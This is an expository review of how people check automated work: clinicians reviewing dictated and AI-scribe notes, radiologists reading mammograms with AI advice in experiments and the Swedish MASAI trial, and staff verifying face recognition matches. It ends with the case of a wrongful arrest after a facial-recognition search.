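Some doctors probably signed notes without reading them. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a row of question marks for the doctor to fill in. Doctors can see these marks without listening to the recording, yet sixteen signed notes (7.4%) still had them, and in three of those the missing word was clinically significant. The study doesn't report how many notes had gaps before signing, so we can't calculate what share the doctors ignored.

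These counts are all probably too low. Two annotators independently marked errors in 33 of the notes, and each missed about 22% of the errors the other found. The annotators had no other task and could check against a reference transcript, so a busy doctor without a transcript is unlikely to do better.

In the study, 63.6% of dictated notes had at least one clinically significant error before any review, and 7.8% did after review by a transcriptionist and then a doctor. The doctors' step reduced the share from 14.7% to 7.8%. O'Kane and colleagues later misleadingly cited the full drop, "from 63.6% to 7.8%", as the effect of human review in a passage about clinicians approving AI drafts. Most hospitals that adopt AI drafting have no transcriptionist checking drafts before the clinician does, so the larger drop is a poor guide to what they can expect.

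### Notes drafted from a conversation

An *AI scribe* removes the need for dictation as well. It records the consultation, a recogniser turns the recording into a transcript, and a language model uses the transcript to draft a note for the doctor to edit and sign. The draft isn't supposed to match the conversation word for word, so the doctor has to judge whether the model kept the right facts as well as whether it stated them accurately.

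*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. Doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They found something missing from 18%, something invented in 11.5%, and material wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. In 5.3% of drafts, at least one error could have done serious harm if left uncorrected. The doctors judged the drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, so they could not count omissions they had forgotten.

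Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 acted or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and searched the 565 resulting notes for errors. One AI model proposed possible errors. A panel of that model and one from another developer, with a third to break ties, then reviewed the more important ones and was told to reject any it could defensibly reject. The panel upheld at least one error in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations in their notes on telephone consultations.

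Fox and colleagues had a model review a sample of notes using the same evidence but different instructions. It judged 28% of the notes faulty under the strictest instruction and 97% under a more lenient one. A scribe's error rate therefore means little unless we know the standard used. The difference between the two teams' rates, 5.3% and 31.3%, could come entirely from what each team counted as an error.

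Fox and colleagues also had two clinicians check a sample of the findings, with some rejected candidates mixed in. The clinicians agreed that 45 of the 46 items were real errors, including all 13 that the panel had rejected. The rejected candidates may well have been real errors too minor for the strict standard. But Fox and colleagues acknowledge that the result could also mean that clinicians tend to confirm flags when asked to.

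There is much less evidence about what doctors fix before they sign. The vendor measured how much doctors changed 960 of the notes in the Davis pilot, and found that they left 14.9% of the drafts unchanged. If serious errors were as common in those drafts as in the others, about eight in every 1,000 notes entered the record unedited with a serious error. Doctors presumably edit bad drafts more often than good ones, which would lower that figure, but the figure also excludes errors that survived editing. Individual doctors changed, on average, anywhere from 1.9% to 69.3% of the words, so drafts from the same scribe got very different amounts of checking.

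*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports that an audit of 50 drafts found a single fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Six doctors each worked from that draft. Five deleted the false procedures, and the least experienced left them in. This is encouraging, but it is only one error, and an unusually easy one to notice for a doctor who knows what was done to the patient.

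### Whether review uses up the time saved

In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) found that five of six AI scribes turned a 15-minute consultation into a structured note in about a minute. That time doesn't include a doctor reading or correcting the note.

O'Kane and colleagues report that editing took a mean of 4.5 minutes per draft in simulations. They cite two 2025 papers for this figure, a case report on simulation testing by Biro and colleagues and a comparison of scribes with human note-takers by Foo and colleagues, but don't say which one it comes from. Doctors in a real clinic may well spend less time editing because, unlike in a simulation, they have other patients waiting.

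Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, used logs from a records system to study 79 clinicians in Hawaii. Among the 45 who used the AI scribe for at least 60% of their notes, time spent in notes fell from 7.14 minutes per appointment to 5.63. Even with the time spent on review, they saved about a minute and a half per appointment, but this came to only 13.6 minutes a day. The study had no control group, and the heavy users were partly those who had found the scribe worth using.

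The clinicians thought they were saving much more time than the log recorded. The share of all participants who reported spending at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours fell from 32% before the pilot to 8% afterwards. In the log for the heavy users, however, after-hours work fell by less than four minutes a day, a change that could be due to chance. Clinicians also reported that writing notes took much less mental effort, which is a real benefit but makes their own estimates of time a poor guide.

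Notes also grew by 7%, to an average of 6,121 characters. That is around 1,000 words, which takes about four minutes to read at an ordinary 250 words a minute. A doctor who read every word would have little more than a minute and a half left for corrections and everything else. Notes often contain imported text that a doctor can reasonably skip, so this doesn't prove that anyone skimmed. But the time saved per appointment is much smaller than the time a full reading takes, and a doctor can increase the saving by reading less, which would look like greater efficiency in a log of minutes spent in notes.

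Better-controlled evidence is a reason to be cautious about how much time scribes save. O'Kane and colleagues summarise a randomised trial by Lukac and colleagues in which only one of two scribes reduced time spent in notes relative to usual care, and the changes were modest. O'Kane and colleagues also found that studies with financial ties to the product reported time savings more consistently than studies without them.

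The burden of checking also varies widely between clinicians, which averages don't show. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* (Duggan, Gervase and colleagues, 2025) reports that some clinicians found the reviewing and editing insignificant, while others gave it as a reason not to use the scribe.

### Missing facts and wrong ones

Many writers on AI scribes argue that a missing fact is harder to spot than a wrong one. According to *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026), a doctor can see a false statement and delete it, but to notice that an allergy is missing, the doctor has to remember that the patient mentioned it. That means reconstructing the visit from memory, which is part of the work the scribe was meant to remove.

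In one example from the dictation study, a doctor prescribed oxycodone every four hours "PRN for pain", meaning only as needed. The recogniser dropped "PRN", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back. The sentence was still grammatical, but it was now an instruction to take an opioid every four hours.

The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. O'Kane and colleagues write that simulation studies confirm omissions may be particularly hard to identify. At least three of the four studies they cite, by Anderson, Asgari, Kernberg and their colleagues, counted errors in AI drafts. They show that omissions are common, but they didn't test whether a doctor reviewing the draft would notice them.

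In the best direct comparison, however, doctors caught missing information about as often as false statements. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects published figures on how well people detect omissions, including this experiment by Biro and colleagues. The doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, some with planted errors, and caught between a quarter and a third of the errors. The experiment involved only 20 doctors and four faulty drafts, too few to rule out a considerable difference between the two kinds of error, but it does show that the doctors missed most of the false statements too.

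The dictation study weakly supports the usual view. The signed notes were still missing 4.7% of the words the recogniser had left out and still contained 3.7% of the words it had wrongly added. The gap is small, and many of the missing words were trivial.

AI models that check notes often miss omissions. Fox and colleagues, who work for a company that evaluates AI systems, gave models a transcript and two versions of a note, one with a planted flaw, and had them score each version separately. Across eight designs, the model gave the flawed version the lower score 79–94% of the time when it contained a false statement, but only 50–63% of the time when a fact was missing, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. So a clinic that adds an automated checker to catch what its doctors miss may get little help with omissions.

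People catch more errors when they can see the source. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians who could read the source document beside the summary found 50.4% of the omissions. Doctors signing notes seldom have time to reread a transcript, so ordinary review probably couldn't do much better than this.

An omission rate does not measure how much the omissions matter. In an often-quoted study by Asgari and colleagues, 50 doctors annotated notes written by a language model and found an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI* presents both as results from nearly 13,000 sentences of generated text, but only the hallucination rate is a share of the sentences in the notes. The omission rate is a share of the sentences in the transcripts. The doctors judged 44% of the hallucinations to be major but only 16.7% of the omissions.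 That works out to 0.65 major hallucinations per 100 note sentences and 0.58 major omissions per 100 transcript sentences, so serious errors of each kind were about equally frequent. In the small emergency-department study, the 50 drafts had six omissions, but when doctors wrote notes on the same cases by hand, they left out the same item 58% of the time.

Turning each omission into a specific question makes it easier to catch. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in the transcript and then check, one at a time, whether each was in the note. Each alert names the missing fact, so the doctor can answer it as easily as the question "Did you say Boston?"

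On notes with one planted omission, the method flagged 24.6% of the faulty notes and 2.7% of the complete ones. On real notes from the three commercial scribes, it flagged 51.7% of those with a known omission and 22.4% of those in which the earlier search had found no errors. About 15% of the notes in that collection had a known omission. At these rates, a clinic would get roughly 270 alerts per 1,000 notes, about 80 of them on notes with a known omission. Some of the other 190 would also be justified, since the earlier search was strict and probably missed some errors. Even so, doctors would dismiss many of the alerts, which can lead people to dismiss all of them.

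A doctor can also confirm facts before there is a draft to review. O'Kane and colleagues advise clinicians to restate key details aloud during the consultation. A doctor who says "So penicillin gave you a rash" is using implicit confirmation. The patient knows the answer and can object at once, and the recording then contains the allergy twice.

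## Radiologists reading mammograms with AI

A cancer that a radiologist misses on a mammogram may stay hidden until the woman finds a lump or comes back for her next screening. Researchers have therefore tested AI both in experiments on old mammograms, where they already know who had cancer, and in trials within screening programmes, where they have to wait to find out. In the experiments, radiologists often followed bad advice. In a large Swedish trial, radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it. These results are compatible, mainly because the experimenters made bad advice far more common than it is in screening.

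### The reading task and three places for AI

A screening mammogram is usually two X-ray views of each breast. A radiologist looks for signs of cancer, such as a mass or specks of calcium, and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. European programmes normally use *double reading*, in which two radiologists read every mammogram and a consensus meeting settles difficult cases. Nearly all the women screened are healthy. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with double reading, radiologists in the Swedish trial recalled about 19 women in every 1,000 and found cancer in five of them.

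*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) describes three roles for AI in this process. AI can replace one of the two radiologists as an independent reader, much like the second typist in double entry. It can triage mammograms by risk, which is a form of selective checking. It can also advise a radiologist by marking suspicious areas and showing a score beside the image, which is the role that comes closest to a confirmation step.

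An AI that reads mammograms separately can't sway a radiologist's first look, but someone still has to decide what to do when the two disagree. In ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital, an AI read the mammograms of about 55,000 women alongside two radiologists. The trade news site DOTmed reports that clinicians recalled only 4.6% of the women flagged by the AI alone, against 14.2% of those flagged by a single radiologist alone, even though the AI identified cancer at a higher rate. Clinicians gave the AI's flags less weight than a radiologist's, which is the reverse of automation bias. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that in earlier results from the trial, radiologists seemed to agree with the AI too often when it flagged a healthy woman and too seldom when it flagged a cancer.

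### Suggestions that were wrong on purpose

The best-known experiment on AI as an adviser is Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which runs from 1 (nothing to report) to 5 (very probably cancer) and determines what happens to the woman next. Each mammogram came with a grade supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

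| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades, suggestion right | Correct grades, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The two columns come from different mammograms, and the radiologists saw a suggestion for every one. So the roughly 80% figures aren't their unaided accuracy, and the drop doesn't measure exactly how much harm the wrong suggestions did. Some of the 12 mammograms may also have been harder to grade.

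The first column shows that radiologists departed from about one in five correct suggestions. Suppose we treat those departures as false corrections, and the correct grades in the second column as errors caught and repaired. The break-even error rate, below which the AI would do better alone, is then about 28% for the very experienced radiologists and 51% for the inexperienced ones. But radiologists often disagree about neighbouring grades, so some of the "false corrections" may have been defensible.

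The experiment also made bad advice unusually common and perhaps unusually persuasive. In the main set, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and they came after ten correct ones that gave the radiologists a reason to trust the source. No real AI produced the suggestions, so the radiologists may have faced mistakes that a working system would seldom make.

### Records and boxes on chest X-rays

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, measured how the same people read the same images without AI. Radiologists looked at 90 chest X-rays, half from patients with lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart and said whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. In the last three sessions, they received sham AI results that marked four of the cancers as normal and eight healthy chests as abnormal.

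The experimenters told the radiologists either that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file or that it would be deleted. In one session, a box also marked the suspicious area whenever the AI classified an X-ray as abnormal.

| Session | Cancers missed, when the AI wrongly said "normal" | False alarms, when the AI wrongly said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
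| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The session without AI always came first, so practice should have helped the radiologists in the later sessions. They did much worse in those sessions on these 12 X-rays, which is fairly convincing evidence that wrong AI results did harm. On the other 78, where the AI was right, they did better with it than without it.

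The evidence for the two remedies is weaker. After Bernstein and colleagues excluded a radiologist who had seen through the cover story, five remained, so each figure for missed cancers rests on 20 readings. The difference between 33.0% and 20.7% is two or three readings. Those four X-rays also had no boxes, because the AI had classified them as normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes on other X-rays saved effort that the radiologists could spend on the unmarked ones. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same 90 images for the fourth time, so practice could explain the improvement just as well.

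Deleting the AI's result significantly reduced false alarms but not missed cancers, probably because a radiologist's mistake is harder to defend when the record shows that they overruled the AI. Nobody in the experiment could be sued, so the effect may be larger in a hospital. A hospital needs the log to measure automation bias, but it also has to consider who will read the log if it wants radiologists to disagree with the AI when they should.

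### A commercial AI's own mistakes

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used errors made by a real AI product. Ten readers from the UK's NHS Breast Screening Programme read 60 mammograms unaided, then read them again six weeks later with the AI. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the mammograms and marked something harmless in another 14.

For cancers the AI missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. Oddly, readers improved on the AI's false alarms, correctly clearing 39% of these healthy women with the AI and only 21% without it. The AI marked every area that scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion, and a low score next to a mark may have reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy woman's mammogram with three marks, two scored 35% and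 one scored 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall unaided, but only two did so with the AI.

Eye tracking showed that, on the cancers the AI had missed, the readers' gaze settled on 0.44 points a second with the AI and 0.47 without it. In the opinion piece *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads*, the radiologist Pesapane uses the eye-tracking results to explain why readers missed these cancers. But a 6% fall in the rate of looking seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. Some readers may have looked straight at the cancer and judged it harmless because the AI had not flagged it, which Jovchevski and colleagues would call strong automation bias. An average over the whole image could also hide a larger change at the site of the cancer.

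Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Three radiologists double-read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and later with it. The table also shows results for the AI alone and for the radiologists who originally read the mammograms in routine screening.

| | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists, no AI | 81% | 67% |
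| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

With the AI's advice, the radiologists' balance between misses and false alarms moved closer to the AI's. They missed 23 more cancers but raised 71 fewer false alarms, so they made fewer errors in total. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many unnecessary recalls are as bad as one missed cancer. The first two rows differ mainly because the study radiologists gradually realised that cancer was common in the set and became more willing to recall, which is the prevalence effect in reverse.

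All of these experiments used sets of mammograms in which cancers or AI errors were far more common than in screening. Average performance can still rise with AI under such conditions. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* tested readers on 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. The readers were better overall at telling cancers from healthy breasts with AI than without it.

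### How far experience protects

In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the others. Two smaller studies suggest that expertise can protect people almost completely. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of invented breast cases with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. When the estimate was wrong, early trainees chose the right next step in 45.3% of cases, down from 77.3%. For advanced trainees, the figure fell from 90.7% to 89.3%. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that false alarms from an AI reduced the share of scans called unremarkable from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers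 but left it at 63% among very experienced readers.

But the readers in the experiment by Taib and colleagues had a median of 14 years' experience, and they still missed most of the cancers that the AI had missed. The kind of error may explain the difference. An expert can look at a harmless bulge in a blood vessel that an AI has marked and recognise it, but when the AI misses a cancer, the expert has to find it without a mark. Readers of the written cases didn't have to find anything, because the description already listed the findings, and the wrong risk estimates were at least 33 percentage points away from the right ones. The more experienced pilots in the study by Mosier and colleagues also did worse when the automation gave no alert. These samples are all small, and no single experiment has compared the two kinds of error across levels of experience with enough readers to settle the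 question.

### How the Swedish trial divided the work

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI, and it used the AI for both triage and advice. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the interim report, describe the procedure:

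1. The AI gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologist can see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marks suspicious areas, but the radiologist first reads the images with the marks hidden.
4. A special flag identifies roughly the riskiest 1%. Radiologists have instructions to recall these women unless the flag is an obvious false alarm.

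The interim results, from the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group, show how well the score separated them.

| AI score | Women | Radiologists per mammogram | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10, without the flag | 2,385 | 2 | 72 | 33 |
| 10, with the flag | 490 | 2 | 136 | 3.6 |

Over the whole trial, Hernström and colleagues counted 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the double-reading group (the interim figure was 44.3%). Almost all of the reduction was in second readings, which only about 8% of the AI group's mammograms needed. Radiologists in the AI group found 338 cancers and raised 772 false alarms, compared with 262 and 765 in the double-reading group.

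Those counts leave out the cancers that everybody missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) waited for *interval cancers*, which are found between screenings, before publishing the full results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Sánchez (2026) gives the main figures in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and 98.5% of healthy women got the all-clear in both groups. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

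The 80.5% slightly overstates the benefit of AI. The interval-cancer rates work out to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other, which brings the known cancers to 420 and 355. Because women were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should have had roughly the same number of cancers to find. Some of the extra 65 may be due to chance, and others were probably cancers that would have surfaced after the follow-up ended, or never. If the AI group had also had 355 cancers and screening had missed 82 of them, the share found would have been 77%. Finding a cancer years early helps if it is dangerous, but not if it would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues report that most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, but Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis of harmless cancers or deaths from breast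 cancer.

### Why screening can improve when readers follow bad advice

Suppose that 100 women with cancer are screened, and that the AI flags 90 of them and gives the other ten a reassuring score. These numbers are invented, but the detection rates are close to those in the studies. Without AI, radiologists find 74 of the cancers, including seven of the ten that the AI would miss. With AI, they find only four of those ten, which is about as large a drop as Taib and colleagues measured. If the flags also help them find 77 of the other 90, up from 67, the total rises to 81. Radiologists then miss three cancers that they would have found without the AI, and find ten that they would have missed. An experiment that looked only at the AI's errors would measure the three additional misses but not the ten additional detections.

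The MASAI researchers also tried to use the AI's influence on radiologists. Lång and colleagues expected a low score to make radiologists less inclined to recall a woman and a high score to make them more inclined. This fits signal detection theory, in which the best threshold depends on the odds. Among all women with a score of 10, one cancer was found per 14 women, so the odds against cancer were about 13 to 1. For scores of 1 to 7, they were about 5,000 to 1. A radiologist who ignored the score would raise too many false alarms among low-scoring women or miss too many cancers among high-scoring women. The AI's influence does harm when the score is wrong, but the score is right often enough for the influence to help on average.

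In the full trial, radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women with the special flag, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. In the interim data, recalling every flagged woman would have added 301 recalls to the total of 861.

The trial can't show how often radiologists in the AI group missed a cancer because of a low score, since nobody read the same mammogram without seeing the score. It compared two whole procedures, and a version that hid the scores might have done better or worse. Lång and colleagues also warn that over-reliance could grow as radiologists repeatedly see that the AI is right.

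### Reading before seeing the AI's answer

Pesapane advises trainees to form their own reading before they look at the AI's, and calls this the least demanding protection available. He also led the most direct test of the idea, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the experimenters shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one grade. The radiologists followed the wrong recommendation in 36.1% of cases when they saw the AI's answer first, and changed their own reading to match it in 33.9% when they gave theirs first.

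Each figure is based on 180 readings, so a gap of 2.2 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The two percentages also measure different things. The first includes any cases in which the radiologist would have made the same mistake without AI, while the second counts only correct readings that the radiologist abandoned. Measuring both in the same way might well erase the small advantage of reading first. So Pesapane's experiment gives little support to his advice, at least when people can still change their answer afterwards.

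People seem to change few of their readings once they have committed to them. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten trainees graded mammograms unaided and, four weeks later, saw their own grades with the AI's output. They changed 9.7% of their grades. Of the breasts that two experts considered suspicious, the trainees identified 72.0% before seeing the AI's output and 82.3% after. However, no group reread the images without AI, so a second look may account for some of the improvement.

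A better argument for having radiologists read a mammogram before they see the AI's result is that the hospital can store their first reading. It can then count how often the AI led them to abandon a correct answer and how often it led them to fix a wrong one. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the AI caused a radiologist to miss a cancer.

### Scores, heatmaps and warnings

Dratsch proposed ways to reduce automation bias, including showing the probability of each output, according to RSNA, the North American radiology society. The scores radiologists see today are not probabilities. In the Swedish trial, a mammogram needed a score of at least 9.8 out of 10 to get the special flag, but radiologists found cancer in only 28% of the flagged women in the interim data. A reader who took 9.8 to mean a 98% chance of cancer would be badly misled. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues,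 low scores may have helped readers dismiss false alarms, but no reader saw the marks without the scores, so the experiment can't isolate the scores' effect. Also, when the AI fails to mark a cancer, the reader sees no score that might make them doubt the AI.

Heatmaps, which colour the parts of the image that most influenced the AI, had the largest effect of any design choice in these studies. In Pesapane's experiment, they cut the share of wrong recommendations that radiologists followed from 36.1% to 17.8% when the AI's answer came first, and from 33.9% to 17.2% when it came second. These figures may overstate the benefit, because the session with heatmaps came last, after the radiologists had already read the same mammograms twice. Also, if the heatmaps still reflected the AI's original reading and not the altered grade, they gave the radiologists a clue that a genuine mistake would not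 provide. Pesapane warns that a heatmap shows where the AI found something, not why, and can make a wrong answer more convincing.

General warnings that AI can be wrong have often failed to stop people from following its bad advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, cites an experiment in which clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice misled doctors trained to use AI. Skitka's training worked somewhat better on her students, perhaps because it covered particular mistakes and how to avoid them. A radiologist who knows only that the AI is sometimes wrong doesn't know which mammograms to doubt.

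### Seconds per mammogram

Researchers disagree about whether AI advice slows reading. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues recorded an average of 21 seconds per mammogram without AI and 13 with it, but they measured only the time until the reader decided whether to flag the mammogram. They also cite an earlier study in which reading time rose from 63 seconds to 72 with AI. AuntMinnie reports that readers in Taib's study took a median of 25 seconds when the AI showed no marks and 34 when it showed four or more, although mammograms with many marks may be harder to read.

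In the Swedish trial, radiologists hid the AI's marks for their first look, and marks were available for only about 30% of mammograms. If looking at them afterwards took nine seconds, the extra time would average under three seconds per mammogram. Lång and colleagues did not measure how much time radiologists saved. They assume 50 readings an hour, and at that rate the 48,444 fewer readings in the full trial would save about 970 hours. Each reading with AI would have to take 79% longer than a reading without it to cancel that saving.

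## People who verify face recognition matches

Police forces and passport offices use face recognition software to search large collections of photographs for a person they can't identify. The software usually produces a short list of people who look similar to that person, and a staff member decides whether any of them is a match. This decision is hard because the search has already discarded the faces that would have been easy to reject.

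### Why a search leaves the hardest comparisons

At an automated passport gate, software compares a traveller's face with one photograph. In a *one-to-many search*, software compares one picture, the *probe image*, with every photograph in a database. It converts each face into a set of numbers, calculates how similar each set is to the probe's, and returns the highest-scoring faces as a ranked *candidate list*. When British police use such lists, an operator verifies any match and passes it to the investigating officer, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

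Suppose one person in 100,000 (an invented figure) looks enough like a certain burglar to fool a careful observer. If a fingerprint leads a detective to a suspect, that suspect is very unlikely to be one of these lookalikes. But a database of 19 million faces would contain about 190 of them, and a search is designed to put them at the top of its list of matches. If the burglar isn't in the database, everyone on the list is innocent, but the list may look just as convincing.

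More accurate software ranks the right person higher if that person is in the database, but it may only find closer lookalikes if they aren't.

### Eight faces and one applicant

The Australian Passport Office searches its database for people who already hold a passport under another name. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested how well people review the results of such searches. For each applicant, commercial software picked the eight most similar faces from more than a million passport photographs. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked lookalike with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to pick the applicant or answer that none of the eight matched.

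In the first experiment, 36 students judged 300 lists each. They were right on 45.1% of lists for adults, 41.1% for adolescents and 39.0% for children. On average, the older photographs of adults were taken nearly ten years earlier and those of children about six years earlier, but children's faces change faster.

Someone who answered "none of them" every time would have scored 50%, since half of the lists had no match, but would never have caught a fraud. The students scored lower than that because they often picked an innocent lookalike. They still got some information from the faces, since random guessing among the nine possible answers would have scored only 11%.

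The second experiment included passport staff. Everyone judged 180 lists and had 18 seconds for each.

| Group | People | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Routine passport staff | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The routine staff had been in the job for eight years on average, and the job involves checking about 60 such lists a day. Neither their overall score nor the relation between accuracy and years of service suggests that this practice helped. The examiners, who compare faces in detail when colleagues suspect fraud, did better because they picked fewer wrong faces. When the applicant was on the list, they were as likely as everyone else to wrongly answer "none of them".

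The experiment included only seven examiners, so the size of their advantage is uncertain, and it can't show how much of that advantage comes from training and how much from talent. Individual passport officers scored from 20% to 85%, so White and colleagues recommend testing people's ability before giving them this work.

They also suggest halving the software's benchmark scores to estimate how well the whole system works. In a test on 1.6 million police photographs, the same software put the right person in the top eight about 90% of the time, so the estimate for the whole system would be 45%. The rule is rough because the participants' overall scores combine lists with and without a match, and only the lists with a match show how many frauds people would find.

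Fraud is also much rarer in practice than in the experiment, perhaps one application in 400. If staff picked a wrong face on about half of the lists with no match, they would flag about 200 honest applicants for every fraudulent one. But the prevalence effect would probably make them pick fewer faces and miss more frauds. White and colleagues suggest inserting known matches into everyday lists to measure this, as airports insert pictures of weapons into baggage scans.

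### One face and one photograph

People make fewer errors when the lookalikes don't come from a search of a million faces. In White, Kemp and colleagues' *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), 30 Sydney passport officers compared people standing at their desks with photographs on a screen. They accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else and rejected 6% of the genuine ones. The photographs were days old, and the researchers had chosen each impostor from a group of 17 students, so real impostors with old photographs would probably be harder to catch.

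At those rates, officers would reject equal numbers of fraudulent and honest applicants if about 6.5% of applicants were fraudulent. If only 25 of 10,000 applicants were fraudulent, officers would catch 21 or 22 of them and reject nearly 600 honest people. Rejecting that many honest people is tolerable if a rejection leads to another check, but not if it ends the application.

The officers also scored 79.2% on a standard face-matching test, while the general population averages 81.3%. On another test with pairs of photographs, they took much longer than students but did slightly better in only one of four conditions.

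### What a stated match does to judgement

Participants in the candidate-list experiments saw the faces in random order, so they had no ranking to follow. Police and passport staff may see the best match first, or a score beside it. In 2012, Itiel Dror and colleagues studied the effect of ranking on fingerprint examiners, who work from similar lists. The researchers put 3,680 lists into the ordinary casework of 23 examiners and varied the position of the true match. The examiners made more false identifications near the top of the list, even when the right print was further down.

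Matthew Fysh and Markus Bindemann (2018) showed people pairs of faces labelled as the same person or different people, as an automated passport gate might label them. Most of the labels were right. Across three experiments, people were less accurate when the label was wrong.

John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin (2020) found that after seeing a verdict of "same", people needed less resemblance to call two faces a match. They were still comparing the faces, since they could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones as well as people who saw no verdict. A verdict had the same effect whether the experimenters attributed it to a computer or a person, even though participants trusted people's ability less than the computer's.

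In five experiments by Daniel Carragher and Peter Hancock (2023), people matched faces more accurately when they saw answers from a simulated system that was right over 90% of the time. But they remained less accurate than the system alone, because they overruled many of its correct answers and accepted many of its mistakes. They often failed to correct its mistakes even on pairs that people working without the system nearly always got right.

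### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

Police arrested Alvi Choudhury on 8 January 2026 for a burglary committed 100 miles from where he was at the time, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*. Wilding and Booth's *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports that officers handcuffed the 26-year-old software engineer at his home in Southampton and held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police had searched the national database with footage of a burglar in Milton Keynes. The database contained Choudhury's photograph only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021.

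Thames Valley Police apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful. A spokesperson said the arrest was based on "the investigating officers' own visual assessment" after the software's match, and that racial profiling had no influence. But in a reply to Choudhury's complaint, the force accepted that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology".

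Choudhury says that the burglar had lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard, and looked about 18. He says the officers who came to interview him told him they had known from the pictures that he wasn't the suspect. His solicitor, Gould, argues in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that the first officers saw only a broad racial similarity. Gould adds that the database photograph was more than four years old and that the distance from Southampton should have made them doubt the match.

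Both of the force's statements could be true. Officers can look carefully at two pictures and still accept a weak resemblance because they know the software has reported a match. In that case, they would have made their own assessment, but the software would have influenced it. If Choudhury's account is right, other officers reached the opposite conclusion from the same pictures, so poor image quality alone doesn't explain the mistake.

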